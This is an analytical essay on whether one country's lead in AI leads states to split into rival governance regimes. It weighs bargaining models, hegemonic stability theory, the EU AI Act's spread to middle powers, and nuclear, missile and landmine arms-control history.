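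Weaponised interdependence makes countries warier of depending on the leader. Suppose the leader cuts off one country's chips and, after seeing this, the others rate the disadvantage of depending on it at 7. They follow only if 10*L* − 7 is more than 3, so even a lead of 0.90 is no longer enough. A leader that freely uses its hubs to coerce others therefore widens the range of leads that split the rules.

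So far the leader has ignored what the others will do. If a rival institution would reduce the leader's payoff by 2, say through lost customers, then going it alone at a lead of 0.62 is worth 4.2 instead of 6.2. That is less than the 5 it gets from joining, so the leader joins. The threat of a rival has then prevented one, as Morse and Keohane would expect, but only if the leader believes the threat. Faude and Parizek think leaders often won't, because challengers know their own resolve and have reason to exaggerate it. Founding the institution is expensive, which makes it a believable signal. It can restart stalled talks, so that the split eventually leads to a better agreement. Faude and Parizek test this against the Asian bank and the dispute over trade in genetically modified crops. These two cases make the argument plausible but can't show how often this happens.

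With the same numbers, a rival institution founded at a lead of 0.62 would survive a later rise to 0.90, even though nobody would have founded it at 0.90. Once the others have founded it, they cannot recover the 3 they used to set it up, so staying in it is worth the full 6. They would follow the leader only if 10*L* − 5 were more than 6, which no lead can achieve. The order of events could therefore matter as much as the size of the lead, and a survey of states at one moment would not show this.

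The weakest assumption is that the other countries act as one. Facing the same lead, China can found a rival set of rules when Singapore cannot. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, examines South Korea, Singapore and India, and finds that they delay commitments, align with each side selectively and mediate between the two sets of rules. Delay makes sense when nobody knows which technology will win, since an early choice may be hard to reverse. Tran also thinks that lasting non-alignment is harder than it was in the Cold War, because these countries are so closely tied to both powers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives such states a larger role, and expects any new international order to come from middle powers, regional institutions, and networks of officials, companies and NGOs. In that case, the leader's refusal might produce many partial arrangements and no clear rival.

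### Why a leader might want common rules anyway

A leader has its own reasons to fear AI, although the model makes restraint look like a favour to others. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that any state that loses control of its AI in a hurried bid for superiority endangers every other state, and that all states share an interest in keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists. Suppose common rules spare the leader 3 units of harm from accidents and misuse. *G* rises from 8 to 11 and the tipping point from 0.5 to 0.8. The range in which rival rules appear then disappears, because the others follow above 0.8.

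How much a leading country needs common rules depends on which harms it can prevent without them. It can make its own laboratories safer through domestic law. It can also keep chips from terrorists with the help of the few countries that make them, and the controls that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, such as tracking where advanced chips are, would work fairly well among a small group of countries. But it cannot by itself prevent an accident in a rival's laboratory. For that it needs the rival's cooperation, which at present means China's, and it may not need that of the other 190 or so governments. Fear of accidents is therefore a strong argument for a Chinese-American agreement but a weaker one for a universal regime.

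They also expect rivals to use cyberattacks, or even strikes on data centres, to sabotage any project that seems likely to give one state complete dominance. Going it alone would then become more dangerous as the lead grew. If the expected damage is 6*L*², the outside option is worth 10*L* − 6*L*². This never gets above about 4.2, so a leader that values common rules at 5 always joins. It is uncertain whether sabotage is as easy as they suppose, and a frightened leader might hide or harden its data centres instead of negotiating. Still, some of the measures they recommend for keeping such a standoff stable, such as transparency into data centres, would require agreement between rivals.

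A leader may also expect to lose its lead, and China's models are close enough to make this a reasonable expectation for part of the field. Take two periods. If the leader with a lead of 0.62 signs now, it gets 5 in each. If it waits, it gets 6.2 now, but once others have caught up it must accept rules on their terms, worth 3. Let *δ* be the weight it gives to the later period. Signing now is better if

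5 + 5δ > 6.2 + 3δ

that is, if *δ* is above 0.6. A patient leader that expects to be caught should sign early. One that expects its lead to last should not, because waiting gives it 6.2 both times. Two governments in Washington with the same chips and the same rivals could therefore choose differently because they made different forecasts.

The calculation holds only if early rules survive the change in power, and they may not. When China and other rising economies asked for more influence in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, established powers kept both institutions largely as they were. According to Faude and Parizek, China and its partners set up new institutions as a result. If both sides expect rules to last, they also have a reason to hold out for better terms, and the delay can use up the years in which the leader still has something to offer. Early rules are worth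 the 5 in the second period only if the likely challengers benefit enough to stay.

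## Why might one country's lead hold the rules together?

Common rules cost money to run, and every state would rather have another state pay. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economist Charles Kindleberger blamed the chaos of the 1930s partly on the lack of a country able and willing to bear such costs. His argument became the basis of hegemonic stability theory, which holds that common rules are most likely when one dominant state, or hegemon, supports them. Applied to AI, the theory implies that the American lead should bring states together around common rules rather than fragment them.

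### A leader with reason to pay

A state that is large relative to the whole group has more reason to provide something that benefits everyone, and to organise others to provide it. Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, traces this reasoning to Mancur Olson's work on collective action. Suppose a worldwide service that tests AI models for dangerous abilities costs 30 a year and is worth 100 a year to all states together, and each state benefits in proportion to its share of the world's AI. A state with half the world's AI would gain 50, so it would pay the full 30 itself. If a hundred states had 1% each, each would gain only 1, so none would pay.

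Snidal's *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (1985) distinguishes a benevolent version of the theory, in which the leader pays and others benefit, from a coercive one, in which the leader makes others contribute. Both versions assume that the leader supplies a public good, which others cannot be stopped from using. Some of AI governance fits this description. Once a laboratory publishes a method for testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons, any government can use it. Access to chips does not fit, because governments can refuse export licences. Gowa's *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* describes how critics also disputed that free trade, the theory's original example, is a public good. An AI leader might therefore give away safety research while rationing the technology itself.

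The theory also treats rules mainly as an expense. In the outside-option model, the leader also gives up some freedom, and a rich state may object to that much more than to the expense.

### Rules without a leader

Keohane thought the theory did not explain why regimes change later than the balance of power does, why some institutions last longer than others dealing with the same issue, or why regimes were more extensive in his own time than in the late nineteenth century, the supposed age of British leadership. He attributed these gaps to the theory's focus on the supply of regimes alone. States also demand regimes, because they make agreements easier to negotiate and reduce uncertainty about what others will do. In *After Hegemony* (1984), he concluded that cooperation can outlive a dominant state because institutions let members check on one another and keep dealing with one another.

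This is less encouraging for AI than for trade or finance. Keohane wrote about institutions that the United States had helped to found at the height of its dominance and that other states had used for decades. The main AI bodies are a few years old and impose few obligations, so there is much less to preserve. Keohane also expected that, as dominance declined, regimes that control members' behaviour would increasingly be joined by regimes that insure members against shocks. For AI, that might mean fewer limits on developers and more agreements between states to help one another after a cyberattack.

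Snidal goes further and shows with simple models that a dominant state's decline can make the outcome both better overall and fairer. To illustrate this with the testing service, suppose a larger version costs 70 and is worth 160, and that the leader has 50% of the world's AI while fifty small states, too many to organise, have 1% each. The leader would gain 50 − 30 = 20 from the small service and 80 − 70 = 10 from the large one, so it builds the small one. The world as a whole would gain 70 from the small service and 90 from the large one.

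Now suppose the leader's share falls to 40% and two other states rise to 25% each. Together the three gain 90 − 30 = 60 from the small service and 144 − 70 = 74 from the large one, so they build the large one. If they split the cost in proportion to their shares, the leader gains about 33, compared with 20 when it was stronger.

But each of the three would do better still if only the other two contributed. A state with 25% gains about 21 by contributing. If it refuses, the other two still find the small service worth building, and it gains 25. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, a study of great powers acting jointly as a "group hegemon", also argues that power and worldwide interests are not enough without an institution that shapes how the members behave. For AI, such a group would have to include the United States and China, and rivals find it especially hard to trust each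 other to contribute.

### When everyone wants one standard

States can also want a common rule but disagree about which one. Krasner argued in a 1991 article, *Global Communications and National Power*, that this was the usual problem in communications. He saw states as choosing among bargains on what economists call the Pareto frontier, where no one can gain unless someone else loses.

The simplest model of this is a coordination game that economists call the battle of the sexes. With the payoffs that Jost, in *Battle of Sexes Games*, uses, suppose that the United States wants standard A for reporting AI accidents and China wants standard B. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second the Chinese one:

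| | China uses A | China uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **United States uses A** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **United States uses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Once both countries use the same standard, neither gains by switching alone. Without an agreement, they can easily choose different ones. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each picks its own favourite three times in four, so their choices match only 37.5% of the time and each gets an average payoff of 0.75. A country that accepts the other's standard gets 1, so giving in is better than having no agreement. Jost advises players to look for a focal point, an outcome that everyone regards as the obvious choice. For AI, an existing text such as the OECD's definition of an AI system could serve as one.

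Power matters once a country can do reasonably well with a standard of its own. Suppose separate standards are worth 1.5 to a strong country, meaning one with a large market and many partners, and 0.5 to a weak one. If only the United States is strong, it keeps A whatever China does. China gets 1 by following and 0.5 by refusing, so it follows. If both are strong, each gets 1.5 by keeping its own standard and 1 by adopting the other's, so the standards split.

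Even then, a deal is possible. Separate standards are worth 3 in total and a common one is worth 4, so the United States could pay China 0.75 to adopt A, and both would be better off than with separate standards.

In this game, concentrated power leads to one standard and evenly matched power leads to two, the reverse of the outside-option model. The results differ because the leader in this game wants a common standard, while the leader in the outside-option model would often prefer none.

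Krasner's own findings are more mixed than one would expect from the game. Where power was very unequal and states disagreed on basic principles, as over international radio broadcasting, no regime formed. Regimes formed where no state could settle the matter alone. A strong state can therefore decide the standard without preventing agreement only when it needs other states to use that standard. Such a need is plausible for accident reports, which are more useful when every country records the same facts. It is less plausible for a limit on how capable a model companies may train, because a leader that dislikes the limit can do without one.

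### Rival standards need rival powers

Daniel Drezner's *All Politics Is Global* (2007) extends the argument to many states. He classifies international regulation by whether the great powers agree among themselves and whether their interests conflict with those of other states.

| Among the great powers | Between great powers and others | Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Little conflict | Harmonised standards | One set of rules applies widely |
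| Agreement | Serious conflict | Club standards | The great powers set rules in a small group and press others to adopt them |
| Conflict | Little conflict | Rival standards | Each great power recruits followers for its own rules |
| Conflict | Serious conflict | Sham standards | States sign a common text that nobody enforces |

Rival standards require at least two powers that disagree and can each sustain a set of rules. If one country dominates, others may resent it but will probably still adopt its rules, however reluctantly. More great powers also mean more possible disagreements. Suppose each pair of powers has an 80% chance of agreeing, independently of the other pairs. Three powers would then all agree 51% of the time (0.8³), and five would all agree 11% of the time, because five powers form ten pairs. Real disagreements are not independent, so these figures exaggerate the effect.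 Still, spreading AI capability among more countries could divide norms more than concentrating it does.

Drezner, however, measures power by the size of a country's internal market, not by its technology. In 2007 he counted two great powers, the United States and the European Union. By that measure, the Union is a great power in AI regulation even though it has no company at the frontier, and China would now be a third because of its market. Rival standards would be possible no matter who had the best models. This supports the view that concentrated capability makes no difference to whether norms fragment.

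### Can Europe's market outweigh America's lead?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the European Union's influence over rules in other countries. Companies can spread European rules by applying them worldwide, because making one product is cheaper than making two, and foreign governments can spread them by copying the law. In her account, the effect requires a large market, officials able to enforce the rules, a preference for strict rules, customers who can't easily move elsewhere, and a product that is hard to divide into a European version and a laxer one.

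The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a good test of the idea, because the EU has a large market but builds few leading models. The Act sets duties for high-risk uses, such as judging job applicants, and separate duties for general-purpose models. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether other governments have copied it. The paper defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction with no frontier developer but some influence over how people use frontier models. Its twenty jurisdictions include the EU itself, France, Germany, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria.

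The team searched official texts published by 30 July 2026, including laws, guidance, strategies and bills. It looked for four things:

- duties to assess systemic risks
- duties to test models or check claims about them
- prohibitions, and ways of detecting breaches
- duties to report serious incidents

The researchers sorted provisions by these subjects and by legal force. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a result. Language models proposed most of the classifications, and researchers checked each one against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

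The search found 101 relevant instruments with 382 provisions, of which 85, or 22%, are binding. The EU accounts for 26 of the binding provisions, Brazil for 18, Britain for 12 and South Korea for 8. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. Eleven cover all four subjects in some form, including France and Germany, where EU law applies directly. Schwab and colleagues conclude that middle powers have converged on which subjects their rules cover but not on how binding to make them.

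Few jurisdictions have copied the AI Act closely. No other jurisdiction in the sample has adopted its category of general-purpose models by name, though its approach to high-risk uses has spread further. Chile's government modelled a bill closely on the Act, but the bill has been before the legislature since 2024, and Chilean experts expect it to go no further in its present form. Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria have also drafted binding duties for developers but have not enacted them.

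South Korea comes closest, since it also uses training compute to decide which models to regulate. But its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European one, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a severity test. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be presumed to carry systemic risk in Europe but would fall outside the Korean category. The Korean threshold matches the one in California's law on frontier models, though this could be a coincidence.

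The EU appears complete partly because Schwab and colleagues drew some of their categories from the AI Act. That choice should also have made imitations of the Act easier to find, so finding few is stronger evidence that they are rare.

Governments outside the frontier mostly regulate the banks, platforms and public agencies that use models, because they already supervise those organisations. In the survey, only six of the 136 provisions on testing are binding, and at most two of those, in the EU and South Korea, require a model's developer to test it. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 concern what people do with AI and 24 concern what a system can do.

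Concentration may therefore change the content of national rules without creating rival ones. California, which has frontier developers, puts duties on them directly, which is consistent with governments regulating whoever they can reach. However, the sample excludes the United States and China, so it offers no proper comparison with countries that have frontier developers. It also excludes military AI.

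These findings cast doubt on the Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It*, which argues that dozens of nations are building incompatible AI rules. Most of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues found are not legally binding, so they cannot conflict in law. Some non-binding rules do have force in practice. For example, an expert the team interviewed said that Japanese companies treat ministry guidance as an order. Even so, most of the variety among middle powers consists of weak rules on similar subjects rather than opposing blocs.

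### How foreign developers respond

Countries that don't copy the AI Act can still feel its effects if developers follow it everywhere. Switzerland has little AI law of its own, and an expert reviewer says this is because it relies on the Act reaching across borders. Whether other countries can do the same depends on how much it costs developers to keep a separate version for Europe. Suppose that following European rules outside Europe would cost a developer €10 million a year. If a separate version only requires €1 million of extra paperwork, the developer will keep two sets of documents. If it requires training a second model for €200 million, the developer will sell the European version worldwide.

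Schwab and colleagues report arguments for and against EU rules spreading to other markets. The argument against is that companies can keep the same model everywhere and change only the documents, so the EU's AI Act should have less influence than Europe's data protection law, which led companies to rebuild their systems. The argument for is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself. Customising a model for each market is expensive, so the code should become a worldwide minimum for the companies that sign it. This second argument is stronger for the most capable models, where reducing a risk may require changes in training, than for transparency reports, which a company can write for Europe alone.

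The code is voluntary, and the Act's legal duties apply whether or not a company signs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. Signatories also have some freedom in how they carry out the commitments, and the EU's AI Office may lack the staff to check compliance closely. Signatures are therefore weak evidence that European law has changed how American companies train their models.

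The EU also postponed part of the Act through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 and delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Other countries have imitated these duties more than any other part of the Act. The Omnibus also removed the European Commission's power to extend a code to companies that had not signed it. The duties for models with systemic risk, which matter most to frontier developers, remained in force.

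The delay weakens the Brussels effect but does not disprove it. Companies have less reason to redesign products for rules that may change again, and foreign legislatures have less reason to copy duties that Europe has not yet applied. Whether the delay is evidence of American power depends on its cause. If European officials feared a clash with Washington over American companies, market size alone was not enough to keep the rules on schedule, and the country with the leading developers had some influence over rules in a market it does not govern. If the technical standards were not ready, the delay is weak evidence about power. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. A large fine that the EU imposed and collected would be better evidence of whether it can enforce its rules than the postponement is.

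### What each theory predicts

The theories disagree most about two evenly matched rivals. The outside-option model predicts common rules, because neither side does well enough alone. Hegemonic stability theory predicts weaker rules, and Drezner's typology allows for rival sets of rules. Periods when two powers were nearly equal are therefore especially useful for telling the theories apart, provided the powers were equal in the kind of power each theory is about. A country can lead in computing power but be one of several with similar market size, so the same year may count as a period with a single leader under one theory and as a period with several comparable powers under another.

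| Theory | One leader | Two rivals | Wide diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside-option model | Rival rules if the lead is large; the leader's rules for all if it is overwhelming | Common rules | Common rules |
| Hegemonic stability theory | Strong common rules, which the leader pays for or imposes | Weaker common rules | Few common rules |
| Snidal's small group | Common rules, perhaps on a smaller scale than the world needs | Common rules if both contribute | Common rules if a few large states can organise; otherwise few |
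| Keohane's institutions | The leader helps to found common rules | Existing rules can survive | Existing rules can survive, with more insurance against shocks |
| Krasner's coordination game | The leader's standard, or none if it does not need the others | One standard if the winner compensates the loser; otherwise two | One standard if there is an obvious choice |
| Drezner's typology, by market size | Harmonised or club standards | Rival or sham standards if the two disagree | Rival or sham standards more likely |
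| Brussels effect | A large, strict market's rules spread if separate versions are costly | The same | The same, if a large, strict market remains |

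## What do nuclear weapons and other arms control cases show?

From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. No country's lead in AI comes close to that, so these four years are the clearest case of how states respond when one of them has a military technology to itself. The outside-option model predicts that other states will accept the leader's rules when the lead *L* is at its maximum of 1, as it was then. Most did, but the Soviet Union refused, and a treaty on atomic weapons could achieve little without it.

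### The American plan and the Soviet reply

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly voted without dissent to create an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve governments, which would propose ways to keep atomic energy peaceful. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972) traces how the American government prepared for the commission. Dean Acheson of the State Department headed a committee, and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, a senior public official, did the technical work. The board's best-known member was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

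The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 started from the fact that a power station and a bomb need the same raw material and most of the same processing. An inspector who found a national uranium plant would therefore have to work out what its owners intended. To avoid this problem, the report proposed giving all the dangerous work to an international Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would own the uranium mines and run the plants, so any government caught running its own would be breaking the rules, whatever its reasons.

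The Authority would also spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would be far ahead if the system collapsed. A government could still seize the plants on its soil, but the consultants estimated that it would then need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, which would give other states time to respond. Lilienthal conceded that this was only a warning device. The consultants also thought they could contaminate, or "denature", nuclear fuel so that it would run a reactor but not explode, which would let governments keep ordinary reactors. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that denaturing fuel in this way is not technically possible.

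President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and changed it. On 14 June he told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded by proposing to ban the bomb first and discuss controls afterwards.

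| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | The Authority owns the mines and runs dangerous plants | The Authority runs dangerous plants; companies keep mining under its supervision | Governments keep both |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up at a stage to be negotiated | The United States gives them up once controls work | The United States destroys them within three months |
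| Inspection | Limited, because the Authority runs the plants | Inspectors can enter and leave freely | A committee studies the matter |
| Punishment | Left open | Fixed penalties that no state can veto | Each state punishes violators under its own law; the veto stays |

### The order of the steps

Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium, and the American delegation never said when the United States would hand over its bombs. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, compared this to a card game. The Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this arrangement a hidden American veto, because the United States could stop after the early stages having given up very little.

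The Soviet order put the risk on the United States instead. It would destroy its bombs and then depend on talks about controls that might fail. Despite its monopoly on the bomb, the United States felt weak in Europe because it had sent most of its soldiers home, discharging nearly 7 million from the army by April 1946, while the Soviet Union kept its large forces. Vannevar Bush, a presidential science adviser, warned that giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet Union stronger overall.

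Some invented numbers show why each side wanted the other to go first. Suppose the Soviet Union gains 10 if the whole process succeeds, loses 6 if the Americans see its mines and then stop, and gets 0 if it refuses. With *p* as its estimate of the chance that they will finish, it accepts Baruch's order if

10p − 6(1 − p) > 0

that is, if *p* is above 0.375. Suppose the United States gains 8 from success but loses 20 if it disarms and the Soviet Union then blocks controls. It accepts the Soviet order only if it puts the chance of Soviet cooperation above 20/28, or about 0.71. Negotiators often deal with such mistrust by dividing a bargain into small exchanges. This was difficult in 1946, because the location of a mine can't become secret again, and even a few hidden bombs would have mattered.

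Inspection, which Gromyko called incompatible with national sovereignty, posed a similar problem. Soviet negotiators later accepted periodic visits to declared plants but no permanent inspectors, and they largely left the search for hidden plants out of their proposals. Inspectors who mapped Soviet plants would also have identified targets for an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

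The public argument was mostly about the veto. Wu points out that the United States had supported the veto during the UN Charter negotiations, because the administration would not let others order American troops into action. Baruch now wanted an exception for atomic violations. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the issue meaningless, because no vote in the Security Council would restrain a great power that had decided to build bombs. The other states would have to threaten war, with or without a veto. But Baruch had stressed the veto so strongly to the American public that he could hardly give way on it.

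Meanwhile, the United States kept developing its weapons. It carried out the first postwar nuclear test on 1 July 1946, seventeen days after Baruch's speech, according to Atomic Archive's *The Beginnings of the Cold War*.

### Ten votes and two abstentions

On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report that largely followed the American plan, with ten votes in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home that Gromyko's main objections were that the report did not place the control system within the Security Council, that it amounted to rewriting the Charter's rules on the veto, and that it did not make a ban on atomic weapons the first step.

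The two sides disagreed about ownership, inspection and the order of events, as well as the veto over punishments. A contemporary press account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* was far too hopeful in describing the veto as the only major disagreement. The Soviet Union voted against the commission's second report in 1947, and in 1948 it vetoed a Security Council resolution approving all the commission's reports. The General Assembly then backed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but its vote was not binding. The talks stopped in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet nuclear test.

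Documents from Stalin's files make it doubtful that better drafting would have changed the outcome. In August 1945 he had begun a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that a scientific adviser warned Soviet leaders in October 1946 that seeming to oppose any verification made them look weak. A few weeks later, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. He probably did not expect an agreement, and he wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

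American support was also weak. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 his administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating for propaganda. The American plan won most of the votes although neither the United States nor the Soviet Union, the two governments that mattered most, was prepared to carry it out.

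### How much did the monopoly matter?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than were needed to produce it. Some came directly from the monopoly. American officials thought the bomb gave them bargaining power, and it was hard to design a safe transition when only one side had bombs. But the two governments were also quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and Stalin did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. These obstacles would probably have remained even if both sides had had the bomb.

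Zaidi and Dafoe list equality in both nuclear and conventional forces among the changes that might have produced an agreement, because a symmetrical bargain would have been easier to find. This supports the claim that concentration divides states. But they also list Soviet willingness to accept a junior position, which would have brought the Soviet Union under the leader's rules, as in Gruber's argument. Soviet leaders refused partly because they expected to have their own bombs soon. A state's current share of a capability can therefore be a poor predictor of how it will bargain.

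American forecasts of how long the lead would last varied widely. In September 1944 Bush and his fellow adviser James Conant told the Secretary of War that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked high-grade uranium, which the United States was secretly trying to monopolise. Bush and Conant were nearly right about the date, but most officials planned for a longer monopoly. In the two-period model, whether a leader should sign early depends on such forecasts. With its controls on advanced chips, the United States is again betting that it can prolong its lead by restricting a scarce input, as it tried to do with uranium.

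A few Americans wanted to use the monopoly to force an agreement. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on its nuclear plants. Truman's government made no such threat. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to a public tired of war, officials who thought such an attack un-American, and the belief that there was plenty of time. The United States was unwilling to threaten others despite its overwhelming lead, a possibility that the model's simple payoffs leave out.

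### Shutting out the allies

The monopoly also strained relations between the United States and its allies. British scientists had worked on the American bomb, and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed during the war that their countries would keep cooperating after it. In April 1946 Truman told the British that the agreement covered only basic science. That summer Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act. Wu explains that it restricted information about weapons and banned exchanges on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. An approved treaty would have overridden the Act, so Congress had left room for the Baruch Plan.

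Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952. The Act had removed the cheaper option of relying on American help, though it did not start the British project, which had resumed after Hiroshima. Congress relaxed the law in 1958, only after Britain had shown, by testing a hydrogen bomb, that it could manage alone. The two countries have cooperated closely on weapons ever since.

Losing access to American technology did not lead Britain to support rival rules. It voted for the American plan in December 1946, only months after the Act became law.

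### Common rules after the monopoly

Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1953 to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy. It opened in 1957, eight years after the monopoly ended, with both superpowers as members. Its inspectors check the records and materials that governments place under its safeguards, but the agency does not own the world's uranium mines or run its reactors. It therefore depends on the kind of inspection that Lilienthal's consultants had thought inadequate by itself. Current proposals for a similar AI agency follow a model that did not limit the nuclear powers' arsenals.

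By 1968 five states had tested nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, and the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All others promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards, in return for a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Nearly every state has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

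The superpowers were still hostile when they agreed to the 1968 treaty, so hostility alone cannot explain why they failed to agree in 1946. The end of the American monopoly may have helped, as the outside-option model predicts, but the treaty also required much less of them. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would have surrendered every bomb and the Soviet Union would have opened its territory, while in 1968 both kept their arsenals and accepted no inspection of them. In the model's terms, *K* had fallen as well as *L*. The agreement also came nineteen years after the first Soviet test, so the end of a monopoly does not quickly produce common rules.

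The main nuclear suppliers formed their own group after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes. Seven countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in London the next year and agreed on conditions for nuclear exports. The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members and decides by consensus. Developing countries have complained that it withholds technology that the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises them, but its members say their controls are a way of enforcing the treaty. The leading country can still obtain exceptions. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to allow nuclear trade with India, although India had not joined the treaty.

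Many states without nuclear weapons came to see the promise of disarmament as empty. In 2017, 122 of them voted for a Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possession for everyone. It took effect in 2021 and has more than 70 parties, none of which has nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France declared on the day of the vote that they would never join. Supporters consider the new treaty a way of carrying out the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they have stayed in both. But the two treaties differ on whether five states may have nuclear weapons for the time being. This division between states that rely on nuclear weapons and states that do not appeared when nine states had them, so it did not require a single leader.

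### A club for missiles and a ban on landmines

Missile technology has no equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1987 the United States and six allies, including Britain, West Germany and Japan, founded the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement to restrict exports. Its strictest limits apply to rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Several states with advanced missiles were not members at first. Russia joined in 1995. China has promised to follow the guidelines and applied to join in 2004, but the members have not admitted it.

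The Missile Technology Control Regime probably slowed some programmes by making parts harder to buy. It did not stop North Korea, a non-member, from building missiles and selling them to others. No rival organisation with its own rules emerged. In 2002 a much larger group of states adopted the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary commitment to show restraint and announce launches. The regime also constrained its founder, the United States, which wanted to sell large drones. When the other members would not agree to loosen the rules, the United States announced in 2020 that it would interpret them less strictly for slower drones. It could do this because the guidelines were voluntary and it had the drones to sell.

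The landmine convention took the opposite course. Anti-personnel mines are cheap, and dozens of countries made them, so no leader could control the supply. In 1996, UN talks that required consensus produced only limits on the mines' use. Canada then invited willing states to write a complete ban outside those talks, and 122 states signed one in Ottawa fourteen months later, in December 1997. The United States, which had sought an exception for Korea, did not join, and neither did Russia, China, India or Pakistan. The earlier limits remained, and many states belong to both agreements. The two do not conflict, because a state that obeys the ban also obeys the limits. Cihon and colleagues note that the powers leading in AI have been reluctant to accept rules on weapons such as these mines.

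Some states outside the convention have changed their conduct. Governments have almost stopped openly trading anti-personnel mines with each other, and far fewer countries make them. The United States has hardly used them since the 1991 Gulf War. The convention cannot explain all of this, because Congress stopped American exports in 1992, five years before the convention, and a country with a strong air force needs mines less than most. American policy has also remained unsettled. President Obama limited the use of mines to Korea, Trump lifted the limit in 2020, and Biden restored it in 2022 but approved sending mines to Ukraine in 2024. Russia changed much less and has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022.

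Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the convention, citing the Russian threat, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention, although the text has no provision for suspension and does not let a state's withdrawal take effect while that state is at war. About 160 states remain. The five that left all border Russia, which suggests that a ban without a major military power is weakest among that power's neighbours. Any rule on military AI that a leading power refuses could lose support in the same way, since that power's neighbours would have the most to fear from keeping the rule.

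### What the cases can and cannot establish

| Case | Who had the capability | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | The United States alone | No common rule, and two rival proposals | Deadlock within seven months; talks suspended after more than three years |
| IAEA, 1957 | Three states with bombs | Nearly universal agency with limited powers | Eight years after the monopoly ended |
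| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Five states with bombs | Nearly universal rule with unequal duties | Nineteen years after the monopoly ended |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1975 | A few exporters | Club linked to the treaty | One year after the Indian test |
| Nuclear ban treaty, 2017 | Nine states with bombs | Rival rule on possession | 49 years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Missile regime, 1987 | Several states, some outside the club | Club, then a voluntary code | Fifteen years from club to code |
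| Landmine convention, 1997 | Dozens of states | Broad ban without the main military powers | Fourteen months from invitation to signature |

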